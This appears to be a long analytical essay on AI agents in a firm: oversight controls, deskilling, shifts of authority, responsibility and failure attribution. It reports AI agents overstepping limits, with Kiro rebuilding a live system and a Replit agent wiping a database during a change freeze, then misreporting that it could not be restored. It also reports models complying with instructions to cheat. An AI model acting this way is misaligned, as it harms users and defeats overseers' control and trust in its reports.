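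*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly 18,000 coding sessions that open-source developers had agreed to share. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5–5.2% of turns, and they corrected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Anthropic had found instead that it asked more often than people interrupted. Given these conflicting results, a firm shouldn't count on an agent to stop when it is unsure.

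This pushback did not make the code safe. Users objected about as often when the agent wrote nearly all of the code as when the user and agent wrote it together, but the agent's code introduced 3.2 times as many security weaknesses per line, though the projects may have differed too. Still, users may never notice that a stranger can read the customer database, because that is harder to see than a broken button.

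The wholesaler has four main ways to control its 2,000 daily decisions.

| Control | Staff it needs | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every order | About 21 people | Errors that reviewers miss or approve out of habit |
| Check a random 5% afterwards | About one person | Nearly every individual error |
| Set limits in advance | Somebody to keep them up to date | Errors within the limits |
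| Monitor, with power to stop | Depends on the number of alarms | Whatever happens before anyone notices |

Sampling is a good way to find out how common errors are. If 3% of orders are wrong, a daily sample of 100 will include about three, and has a 95% chance of including at least one. But if a fault affects only one order in a thousand, each day's sample has about a 10% chance of including a case. The wholesaler would typically wait ten days to see the first one, and about 20 such orders would have gone out by then.

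Of the four, only limits work when nobody is paying attention. If agents can release at most £5,000 per order and £100,000 a day, the wholesaler can't lose more than £100,000 of goods in a day, however badly the agents behave. But people loosen limits that get in their way. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. One reason, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is that a strictly limited environment needs new settings every time the agent needs a new capability.

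Monitoring works if the harm is slow or reversible. The credit manager can stop an order until the lorry leaves, but she can't take back a letter once it has been sent. She also has to notice that something is wrong, and agents tend to fail without any error message, according to a column in The Irish Times. Brian Elliott, a former technology executive quoted in the column, has learned to run no more than two or three agents at once. That is one person's experience, but a plan that gives each employee ten agents to watch should probably start with a trial.

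Each control makes up for weaknesses in the others, so the wholesaler should combine them. It could cap the total the agents release each day, check a sample of the small orders, and reserve the credit manager's five or ten minutes for large orders from shops she knows something about.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A reviewer who no longer does the work herself may become worse at spotting mistakes in it. Marx and colleagues warn of "uninvention", in which a company automates a process and then loses the knowledge of how to do it, but they offer no data. Evidence from other fields is mixed.

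The most direct evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

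Professional Go players seem to have chosen better moves since AI overtook them, according to *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023), which examined more than five million moves over seven decades. Players study with AI but compete without it, so they have a strong reason to learn from it. A doctor or credit manager who can use AI throughout the working day has much less reason to.

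How the AI helps also matters. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly a thousand school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot did better while practising, but when they lost access to it they scored 17% lower than students who had never had one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. These students were still learning, so the result applies more to a wholesaler's trainees than to its experienced managers. If trainees only approve a model's answers, the firm may have no experienced managers in ten years.

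Marx and colleagues suggest that companies sometimes hand tasks back to people even when a machine could do them. The wholesaler's credit staff could decide 20 of the 2,000 daily orders without seeing the model's answers, which would take them an hour and 40 minutes. This would keep the staff in practice, and the wholesaler could compare their answers with the model's and, two months later, with the record of which shops had paid.

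## How authority moves up, down or out of the hierarchy

Once agents settle most of the wholesaler's 2,000 daily orders, the managers who used to settle them have less to do. Some of their authority could move up to the finance director, who can now see every branch's orders on one screen. Some could move down to clerks, who have a capable model to consult. The rest could leave the hierarchy and pass to a program and whoever sets its limits. Researchers have disagreed about which of these shifts to expect ever since firms bought their first computers.

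### The forecast of 1958

Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler made the best-known early prediction in *Management in the 1980's* (1958). They expected computers and mathematical methods to let top managers take over planning from middle managers. They also predicted that large companies would recentralise and that many middle managers' jobs would become more routine and lose status, while a smaller number would move up towards the top.

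This was only partly right. The number of managers and administrators in the United States roughly doubled after 1983, while other employment grew by less than 50%, according to the management writers Gary Hamel and Michele Zanini. But big companies did lose layers of management. *The Flattening Firm* (Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf, 2006) followed more than 300 large US companies from the mid-1980s to the late 1990s. The average number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive rose from about four to seven, and the number of levels between the chief executive and the heads of divisions fell by about a quarter.

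Wulf concluded in *The Flattened Firm* (2012) that these companies had often pushed decisions up rather than down, because chief executives with fewer layers beneath them got more involved in the business.

The technology itself may not favour either direction. Alain Pinsonneault and Kenneth Kraemer (1997) studied computing in American city governments. Heavier computer use was associated with fewer middle managers in cities where those at the top controlled both decisions and computing, and with more in cities where control was spread out. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the people in charge used computers to get the kind of organisation they already wanted.

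### Common problems and rare ones

In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), Luis Garicano explained why firms have layers. Learning to solve a problem takes time, and so does asking somebody who already knows. It would be wasteful for everyone to learn everything, so workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rare ones up to an expert. The wholesaler's clerks all know how to handle a late payer, but only the credit manager knows how to handle a shop owned by an overseas trust.

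Suppose clerks settle a share z of their orders, and each question they ask takes the manager a fraction h of the time a clerk spends on an order. One manager can then support

n = 1/(h(1 − z)) clerks.

If clerks settle 90% of orders (z = 0.9) and a question takes half as long as an order (h = 0.5), a manager can support 20 clerks. AI could increase this number by helping clerks find answers themselves, which raises z, or by making it quicker to ask the manager a question, which lowers h.

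| Change | Orders clerks settle | Time per question (h) | Clerks per manager | Orders passed up, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.5 | 20 | 100 |
| Cheaper answers | 95% | 0.5 | 40 | 50 |
| Cheaper communication | 90% | 0.25 | 40 | 100 |
| Cheaper communication, less training | 80% | 0.25 | 20 | 200 |

Cheaper answers and cheaper communication both let the wholesaler halve its managers, but only cheaper answers let the clerks decide more.

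The last row shows what a firm may well do once it becomes cheaper to ask a manager. Suppose a clerk handles 1,000 orders a year and settles 900 of them herself. Maintaining the knowledge she needs for the hardest 100 of those 900 costs £1,500 a year. If each question takes £20 of the manager's time, that knowledge saves £2,000, so it is worth paying for. If a question costs only £10, the knowledge saves £1,000, and the firm does better to let her ask. If an AI could give her the same knowledge for £500, the firm would again do better to have her settle those orders herself.

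There is some evidence that technology can move authority either down or up. Nicholas Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2014) studied American and European manufacturers in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*. Plant managers with better planning software, and workers with computer-aided design, tended to have more autonomy. Both groups tended to have less autonomy in firms with internal data networks, which make communication easier. A language model can answer a clerk's question and can also summarise her files for head office, so these findings don't show whether it will move authority down or up.

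### AI that works alone and AI that only assists

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) adds AI to a version of Garicano's model in which some people know more than others. In the model, firms turn computing power, which is plentiful compared with human time, into AI agents that all know the same amount. In one case, the agents can do whatever people do, both handling work and answering questions. In the other, technology or regulation restricts them to answering questions.

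An invented example shows why the restriction matters. Suppose settling all the orders that reach one person in a day is worth 1. A clerk can settle 30% of orders, an AI agent 60% and an expert 90%, and helping with an order takes half as long as handling one. Before AI, there are enough experts that some work alone and earn 0.90 a day. The clerk needs help with 70% of her orders, which takes 0.35 of an expert's day and costs her 0.315. With that help, 90% of her orders are settled, so she keeps 0.585.

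If AI agents can work alone, renting one costs 0.60, because that is what it would produce by itself. An expert who handles the exceptions from five agents produces 4.5 with them, pays 3 in rent and keeps 1.5. Her time is now too expensive for the clerk, who does slightly better by asking an AI agent and ends up with 0.39. If AI can only answer questions, its price falls almost to zero because it can't produce anything by itself. The clerk then settles 60% of her orders for almost nothing, and the expert goes back to working alone.

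| | Clerk earns | Expert earns |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.585 | 0.90 |
| AI that can work alone | 0.39 | 1.50 |
| AI that only assists | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Ide and Talamàs prove that AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people when it can work alone, and the least knowledgeable when it can only assist. They also show that total output is higher when AI can work alone, so a regulator who insists that AI only advise would reduce both inequality and output.

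Whether people move up or down the hierarchy depends on which problems the AI can solve. If it can solve about the same problems as the workers did, it takes over routine work and people move up to handling exceptions. If it can solve the problems that experts can, workers ask the AI instead of the experts, and some of the less expert problem-solvers go back to routine work. The least knowledgeable people gain in this case. In the example, an AI that could settle 95% of orders would leave the clerk with about 0.62, a little more than she had without AI.

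This model doesn't distinguish between being able to solve a problem and being allowed to. At the wholesaler, a clerk whose AI gives her the right answer on a £50,000 order may still need a signature. The model also leaves out conflict over what the right answer is.

### Whether head office can learn what branches know

Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners could not run an economy well because much useful knowledge is local, temporary and scattered among millions of people. The same argument supports letting a branch manager decide on credit for shops she visits. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens this argument. If software can record what local people know, and a central system can process all of it, organisations have less reason to leave the decisions with them.

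Suppose a shopkeeper mentions on the phone that he is losing his lease. Ten years ago, only the branch manager would have known. Now software transcribes the call, and a model at head office cuts his credit limit the same afternoon. This also weakens the manager's bargaining position. When only she knew her shops, the firm had to keep her happy and give her enough control that she had a reason to learn about them. Once that knowledge is in its files, the firm can use it without her.

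Much expertise is tacit, meaning that people have it but cannot put it into words. This is a weaker defence of Hayek than it used to be because, as Ide and Talamàs point out, AI learns from examples without anyone writing down the rules. But somebody still has to find out the facts, as Chen and colleagues' loan officers did. If head office makes the decision, the branch manager has less reason to visit the shop, as Athey and colleagues' employee searches less when the AI has priority. A firm that centralises because its local records are excellent might find two years later that nobody has kept them up to date.

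Speed is another common objection. Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, repeat Hayek's point that decentralised systems adapt to local news faster than any central one. (They founded a company that builds infrastructure for AI agents in businesses, and their paper predicts smaller, more specialised firms.) The point about speed is not very convincing for credit orders, because a model can read a transcript in seconds and most of the delay comes before anyone records the news. They also accept that AI can make monitoring and reporting inside a firm cheaper, which by itself would favour larger firms.

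AI could also move authority down the hierarchy, because clerks can use the same model that informs head office. *AI and jobs*, a review of the evidence (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), reports that on simple tasks AI tends to help inexperienced and weaker workers most. A firm could therefore let clerks decide orders that once went to a manager. However, some of the gain may come from "passive pasting", the review's term for workers handing in the AI's output unchanged. A clerk who does this has formal authority over the order, but the real authority belongs to whoever chose the model and wrote its instructions, probably someone at head office.

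### What staff will tell the machine

People may also have reasons not to report what they know. *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (Sinchaisri and Wang, 2026) models two managers who report to an AI assistant, which forwards each report unchanged to the other manager. Each manager then decides for their own branch. They know whether their branch needs more or less stock, and each wants a stronger or weaker response than the firm does. The AI has the firm's overall forecast, and the firm chooses how much of it to reveal before the managers report.

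The firm wants manager i to change her stock by θhXᵢ. Here θ is the forecast, h is how strongly to respond to it, and Xᵢ is +1 if her branch needs more stock and −1 if it needs less. She would prefer Dᵢ = (θh + βTᵢ)Xᵢ, where Tᵢ is +1 for a keen manager and −1 for a cautious one, and β is the size of the bias. She chooses her actual change, aᵢ, to minimise

(1 − γ)(aᵢ − Dᵢ)² + γ(aᵢ − aⱼ)²,

where aⱼ is the other manager's change and γ is how much the two need to match.

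With h = 1, β = 2, γ = 0.5 and a forecast of 5, a branch that needs more stock should add 5 pallets, but its cautious manager wants to add 3. She doesn't know whether the other branch needs more stock or less. If she reports her wishes honestly, the other branch's manager will add 1 pallet on average to stay closer to her. If she pretends to be keen and says 7, he will add about 2.3, which is closer to what she wants, so she exaggerates. With a forecast of 2.5, she wants to add only 0.5. If she were honest, he would add about 0.2. If she exaggerated, he would add 1.5, which is too much, so she tells the truth. In both cases she is honest about needing more stock, because lying about that would push him the wrong way.

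The AI can get worse information from staff if it gives them better information first. The firm may therefore gain by making a high forecast less precise. If the AI reveals only that the forecast is between 2 and 4, the managers expect 3 and no longer gain by exaggerating. This helps only if the branches don't need to match closely. If they do, Sinchaisri and Wang find that the firm should reveal the whole forecast and let the managers report only facts, because managers who knew each other's wishes would accommodate aims that the firm doesn't share.

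This work is theoretical and has not been tested on empirical data, and the more elaborate policy may not be worth the trouble. In Sinchaisri and Wang's numerical comparisons, revealing everything at the start captured most of the available gain when the managers agreed with the firm on the direction. A human go-between with the same information could follow the same policies. A more basic problem is that even an accurate assistant cannot recover information an employee chose to leave out.

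The managers in this model make their own decisions. If head office made them instead, the managers would have a reason to slant their reports. Wouter Dessein showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) that a boss can therefore do better by delegating than by asking for reports she can't check, as long as the subordinate's aims are fairly close to hers. AI makes delegation less necessary where it can check the reports, for instance by comparing a branch's claims with its sales, but it can't check a report of what a shopkeeper said over lunch.

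### Block's plan to replace its hierarchy

Block, which owns the payment businesses Square, Cash App and Afterpay, has published an unusually explicit plan for doing without middle managers. In February 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced a cut from about 10,000 employees to 6,000, according to Observer's *Jack Dorsey Recasts Block as an A.I.-First Company* (2026). He then explained his thinking in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, an essay written with Roelof Botha, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia who sits on Block's board. They argue that companies need layers of managers to pass information along, because one person can manage only three to eight others, and that AI could carry the information instead.

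Block's staff work remotely, so their plans, code and discussions leave records. An AI system is supposed to use these records to maintain a "world model" of what the company is building, what is stuck and where its resources are. A second model describes customers based on their transactions, and an "intelligence layer" uses it to put together offers. If a restaurant is about to run short of cash before a quiet season, the system would assemble a short-term loan with adjusted repayments and offer it before the owner asks.

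Employees would have one of three roles. Specialists build and run parts of the system and make decisions about their own part. "Directly responsible individuals" each own a problem for perhaps 90 days, such as why a certain group of merchants is leaving, and can draw on other teams to solve it. "Player-coaches" do technical work and help colleagues develop. People would still make ethical decisions and decisions where a mistake could destroy the company.

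Under this plan, specialists would gain decisions that managers used to make, and the loan offer would leave the hierarchy, since no product manager chooses to create it. Whoever picks the problems and appoints their owners would probably gain authority too, because there would be no middle managers to object or quietly reinterpret instructions. Dorsey and Botha don't explain who that is, or who decides when two problem owners want the same engineers. Managers settle such disputes as well as pass on information. Dorsey and Botha recall that Spotify returned towards conventional management as it grew, and that Zappos lost many staff after abolishing management titles. They blame these outcomes on the lack of a technology for routing information, but a world model would not have helped much if the main problem was unsettled disputes.

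Block's financial results don't show whether the plan works. Gross profit in the third quarter of 2026 was $3.2 billion, up 22% on a year earlier, according to Observer's *Block CEO Jack Dorsey Takes A.I. Tools to Market* (2026), but it had grown 24% in the last quarter before the company cut 4,000 jobs. Adjusted operating income rose 92%, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes almost entirely to Cash App's lending. Under standard accounting rules, which count legal and restructuring costs, operating income rose only 5%, according to the German investor report *Block Quartalszahlen* (2026). The job cuts would also save money under any structure.

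Dorsey said in August that Block was shipping products faster despite the cuts (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). He now has a commercial reason to say so, because in November Block launched Builderlab, a platform through which it sells its way of working to other companies. Data on how long decisions take, who makes them and how often someone reverses them would be better evidence, but Block doesn't appear to have published any. Dorsey and Botha say the change is in its early stages and expect parts of it to break. The job cuts may not be over. Dorsey had said that he preferred one large cut to repeated rounds, but Observer mentions a reported second round in November.

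### Taking direction from an AI

Block's world model is meant to inform people, but other organisations already let software direct people's work. In an experiment in a Chinese warehouse, Bing Bai and colleagues (2022) had some workers receive their picking lists from a machine and others from a person, although the same rule produced all the lists. Those who got their lists from the machine thought the process fairer and picked items about 16–18% faster. Picking is simple work, and the workers may have trusted the machine because it had no favourites.

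Language models can also coordinate teams. In an experiment by Zohrehvand and others, cited by Agachan and colleagues, an AI manager raised the performance of human teams through communication alone. The experiment was pre-registered, meaning the researchers committed to a plan in advance. An AI may therefore be able to coordinate people without the right to give them orders. It is less clear whether it could do the rest of a manager's job, and Luna's leniency at Andon Market is a reason for doubt.

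*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) reports interviews with 16 American workers about the systems they used. Doctors received suggestions and kept the final decision. In banks, an automated system approved or refused loans, and staff had to explain its decisions to customers. Two of the five bank employees were branch managers, but they no longer had authority over these loans.

In the remaining jobs, software scheduled shifts, assigned work or made recommendations. Some recommendations became expected practice, through workplace habits or colleagues' expectations as much as formal rules. The software also replaced some of the conversations in which workers had negotiated their work and learned how to do it. These workers needed a way to question the system's pattern of decisions over time, which is hard to do by appealing against one bad shift. The sample is far too small to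 show how common any of this is, and some of the systems could have been fairly simple rule-based programs.

### Fewer managers or wider authority

Companies often say that removing managers gives employees more freedom. When Amazon cut 14,000 corporate jobs in late 2025, it said it wanted to remove layers, and its chief executive had earlier complained of middle managers who "want to put their fingerprint on everything", according to Fortune (2026). Meta's AI team has 50 employees for each manager, so a manager who spent an entire 40-hour week talking to her staff could give each of them 48 minutes.

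According to Aghion and Tirole's argument about overload, when a manager has too much to check, her staff should gain real authority, but only if nobody else takes over the checking. A company could instead replace her approval with an automated rule that leaves her staff less discretion than she did.

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that AI let software developers spend less time on coordination and more on technical work, which made the work more autonomous. The clearest restructuring was in open-source projects, while traditional companies often changed little. Many open-source contributors are volunteers who can simply leave if someone tries to control them, so employees may not see the same benefit.

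The wholesaler can remove a layer of managers by moving their authority down or up, and the organisation chart will be the same either way. Suppose clerks in its branches may approve orders of up to £5,000 and five regional managers approve the rest. Of the day's 2,000 orders, 1,800 are within the clerks' limit and average £1,000, and the other 200 average £20,000. If the wholesaler removes the regional managers and raises the clerks' limit to cover every order, the branches control all £5.8 million of the day's credit. If it gives the large orders to a model at head office instead, the branches control £1.8 million, or 31%.

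## Tracing responsibility when many contributed

Suppose the wholesaler hands its large orders to agents at head office, and they wrongly refuse the shop's £50,000 order. One agent looked the shop up by name and pulled the file of a company with nearly the same name that had failed owing money. The risk agent used this file to estimate a 40% chance of default. A checking agent confirmed that a credit report existed but not that it was about the right shop. A credit manager with 200 cases to clear approved the refusal, leaving the shop with too little stock for its busiest season.

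When the shopkeeper asks who is responsible, he could be asking any of four things.

| Question | What the answer depends on | Likely answer for the refused shop |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the refusal? | What would have happened if something had been different | The wrong file, and the lack of any check on the company number |
| Who was at fault? | Who could and should have acted differently | Perhaps whoever let the agent match companies by name alone |
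| Who must explain it? | Which duties the firm has assigned | The person who answers for credit decisions |
| Who must pay? | Law, contracts and the firm's own promises | The wholesaler, which might recover some of the money from its software supplier |

The answers to who caused a harm, who is at fault and who owes compensation can differ because they depend on different things. The agent that pulled the wrong file helped to cause the refusal, but it cannot be at fault in the way a careless clerk can. The wholesaler might owe the shop money even if everyone working at the wholesaler had been careful.

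### Too many candidates, or none

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson thought it was too simple to blame whoever was in charge, who may have known nothing about the matter, or the whole group, whose members may have behaved very differently. He preferred to judge each person by whether they contributed to the outcome and whether they had an excuse, such as ignorance that was not their fault or pressure they could not resist.

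The credit manager contributed, since she could have refused to sign. But she has a better excuse than the person who set her workload. If she had four hours for her 200 cases, she had 72 seconds for each, and nothing on her screen suggested that the file was wrong.

Andreas Matthias raised a different difficulty in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither could have predicted, so it seems unfair to blame them, and blaming the machine makes no sense. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

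The main reply is that people can assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (Johnson, 2015) argues that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on human choices, not on the technology. *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes that a sufficiently senior person could agree in advance to answer for whatever military robots do. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) argues that developers should give AI agents only the permissions a task needs and document honestly what their systems can do, and that the firms deploying the agents should make sure people can stop them in practice.

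This reply works well for explaining and paying, because people can promise to explain a mistake or compensate its victim without foreseeing that particular mistake. There is also a good economic reason to make the firm that profits from the system pay. Suppose the agents save the wholesaler £200,000 a year in wages but cost the shops they wrongly refuse £250,000. If the wholesaler pays those shops nothing, it will keep the agents even though they do more harm than good.

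The reply works less well for fault, because signing a form does not make anyone careless. But Matthias's argument is also weaker here than it looks. Nobody could have predicted that the agents would confuse this shop with that company, but the person who approved matching by name could have foreseen this kind of mistake, because anyone who has worked with company records knows that different businesses can have similar names. That is usually enough to find fault. If careful people fail to foresee a really new kind of mistake, it seems right to say that nobody was at fault, as with many ordinary accidents, and still compensate the victim.

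### The person nearest the accident

People can also blame the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares some human operators to a car's crumple zone, which is built to crumple in a crash to protect the driver. An operator becomes a moral crumple zone by taking the blame for a technology they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators took this to mean that the valve was closed, and they received much of the blame for the accident.

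Medsker and Virmani see the same pattern in an incident at Amazon in December 2025. The company's coding agent, Kiro, was supposed to fix a fault in a service that tracks customers' costs. Instead, it deleted and rebuilt the live system, taking the service down for 13 hours in mainland China. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error", because an engineer's permissions had been too broad.

Medsker and Virmani, who rely partly on a software vendor's blog, go too far in describing this as a failure that no human could have prevented. Perhaps nobody could have intervened once the agent had started, but somebody could have narrowed its permissions beforehand, and Amazon could have required two people to approve such changes by agents, as it did for engineers. Whether the engineer was a crumple zone depends on facts missing from their account, mainly who chose those permissions and whether the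 engineer knew what the agent could do with them.

The wholesaler's credit manager is at similar risk. She signed the refusal and is the only person named on it, so investigators looking for a name will find hers first.

### Holding the organisation responsible

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can itself be responsible if it faces a choice between better and worse options, can judge them on the evidence, and controls which one it takes. The wholesaler meets all three conditions, since it can decide how to treat applicants, its staff can find out how its rules affect them, and it can change those rules. The voting paradox described earlier supports this view, because a firm can reach a conclusion that most of its reviewers reject, so its decisions are not simply the sum of theirs.

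Blaming only individuals may also assign too little blame for the harm done. In a much-discussed example, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company, and no single lapse seems to account for a disaster on that scale.

One objection to holding the firm responsible is that it can shelter the people in it. The wholesaler pays compensation with its shareholders' money and apologises in the company's name, while the executive who approved the cheap matching rule keeps his bonus. List and Pettit answer that the organisation's responsibility adds to its members' responsibility rather than replacing it. I think this is correct in principle but does little to stop people being sheltered in practice, since a firm may pay quickly so that nobody asks further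 questions.

The firm should compensate the shop first. Only the firm has the records, so the shopkeeper should not have to prove which of a dozen contributors went wrong. The firm should then find out who ought to have acted differently and report its findings to someone who did not make the original choices.

### Dishonest results from innocent instructions

An inquiry into fault usually starts with what people told the system to do. But an instruction can look innocent because the person who gave it left out the dishonest part. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this.

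In the basic task, participants saw the results of ten die rolls in private and reported them, earning from one US cent for a reported 1 to six cents for a reported 6. An honest participant would earn 35 cents on average, and one who always reported a 6 would earn 60. Some of the 597 participants in the first study reported the rolls themselves, while the rest used one of three methods to instruct a machine to report for them.

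| Who reported | What the participant did | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| A machine following rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Chose one of three sets of example reports, from honest to always 6 | About 50% |
| A machine given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

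A second study, with 801 participants, let people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were very similar. People cheated more when they could get the machine to cheat without explicitly telling it to.

The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect of setting a goal. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have seemed honest about 14% of the time. Still, the researchers got the same main findings when they compared the size of the reported rolls instead, so the dial's design doesn't explain all of the difference.

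Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. The participants classified about a quarter of their own instructions as asking for some cheating, and they asked for no more cheating from machines than from humans. But the machines were much more likely to comply. When the instructions called for cheating on every die roll, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. Many of the human agents reported honestly, even though they would have earned more by following the instructions.

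A tax experiment gave a similar result. Participants earned money and declared it, and 35% of what they declared went to the Red Cross. Here people did ask machines to cheat slightly more than they asked human agents to, telling machines to declare 82.9% of their income on average and human agents 85.0%. Across the two tasks, human agents followed roughly 25–40% of the instructions to cheat fully, while machines followed about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task.

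Warnings helped, but a general reminder about fairness and integrity helped much less than a flat ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions. A firm would have to write a separate ban for each kind of cheating it could think of. All four models are now old, and the participants played for cents, so the rates may differ considerably for a current model handling real orders.

The finding still matters for the wholesaler. If the finance director tells the agents to cut bad debts, they may start refusing every shop in a poor district, even though her instruction didn't mention districts. A clerk might have refused to do this if she had asked openly, but using agents removes that obstacle. Even if one agent objects, the others may stop writing to it, as Shen and colleagues found. An inquiry should therefore ask whether she could have foreseen what her goal would lead to, and whether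 she ever checked which shops the agents were refusing.

### What the firm needs to record

Köbis and colleagues mention that delegating to machines may have the advantage of leaving more evidence than delegating to people. The usefulness of that evidence depends on what the firm chose to keep.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded all of each agent's inputs and outputs, its tool results and standing instructions, and the design of the whole system. (This is a different Chen from the one who led the study of loan officers.) If the wholesaler had only the agents' outputs, it would see that the risk agent estimated a 40% chance of default. It would need the inputs to see that another company's registration number was at the top of the file.

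Each agent also needs its own identity. If four agents share one login, the ledger will show only that "the credit system" changed a limit, not which agent did it. The record should include the version of the model, because the vendor may have replaced it since. For human approvals, the firm should record the manager's name, the time, what she saw on her screen and how long she had it open. Otherwise it can't tell whether she was careless or had too little information or time to catch a mistake.

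Agents should write these logs as they act, because an agent's later account may be wrong. According to Medsker and Virmani, in 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit wiped a customer's database during a ban on changes and then told him that he could not restore it, but he later did so by hand.

With a complete record, the firm can replay the decision from any step. It could give the risk agent the right file, run the rest again, and see whether the agents approve the order. A single approval would be weak evidence that the file mattered, because language models can give different answers to the same question. Suppose the agents would approve the order in 30% of reruns even with the wrong file. The firm would have to run the decision perhaps 20 times with each file, and only a clear difference, such as 6 approvals with the wrong file and 18 with the right one, would show that the file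 mattered. The firm also needs the old model, which the vendor may have withdrawn.

### Finding the agent and the step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested how well language models can identify the agent and the step responsible for a failure. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, each labelled by three experts. The experts looked for the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have led to success once the later steps were adjusted to match. Labelling took them 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, and they were unsure about 15–30% of their labels.

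GPT-4o then tried to find the same agents and steps. When it read the whole log at once, it named the right agent 53.5% of the time. It found the right step most often when it read the log one step at a time, but still only 14.2% of the time. Random guessing would find the agent about 21% of the time and the step about 12% of the time, averaged over the two parts of the benchmark in the same way.

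Later methods do better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from the wrong final answer and traces back through the steps that supplied its information. It then works forward through them to find where an error entered and whether any agent corrected it. A separate check looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves at most four suspects, and a model judges which correction would have saved the task.

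| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best method for each column | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues, hand-built system | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues, automatically generated systems | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Chen and colleagues, outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, full record and replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |

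Chen and colleagues studied a different set of 220 failures, and their model had the right answer to each task, which a firm investigating a complaint often won't have. Without the answer, the model found the right step only 27.6% of the time, even with the full record and replay. The study's clearest finding is that recording inputs and system details helps far more than replay does.

Methods have improved since 2025, but the latest gains are small. Liao and colleagues beat the previous best method on the hand-built system by 3.45 percentage points, a difference of two failures out of 58. Their method did worse when they replaced GPT-4o with any of three newer open-weight models, so a firm can't assume that upgrading the model will solve the problem.

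A method can also name the right agent but the wrong step, because one agent may act many times in a run, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out. Knowing the agent may be enough for repairs. All three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in the hand-built system, and the wholesaler could use such a count to decide which agent to fix first. But the firm shouldn't rely on a method that misses the step in half to two-thirds of cases to decide what to tell a particular shopkeeper or whom to discipline.

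### Why a full log may not yield a cause

People disagree about these failures too. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts examined 289 logs and, in up to about 60% of cases, disagreed about which steps caused the failure. In one example, one analyst blames an agent for not searching the web first, while another thinks it was reasonable to begin by writing code. The paper argues that models look worse than they are at identifying the cause of a failure because benchmarks accept only one answer.

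Other annotators have agreed much more closely. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports agreement (Fleiss' kappa) of 0.91 for runs that averaged 29 steps and 0.67 for coding runs that averaged 120. These annotators looked for one critical error, while the experts in the study by In and colleagues could mark any number of steps and had no guidance on what a good strategy was. So the 60% is probably near the top of the range, and a firm with clear written procedures should see less disagreement.

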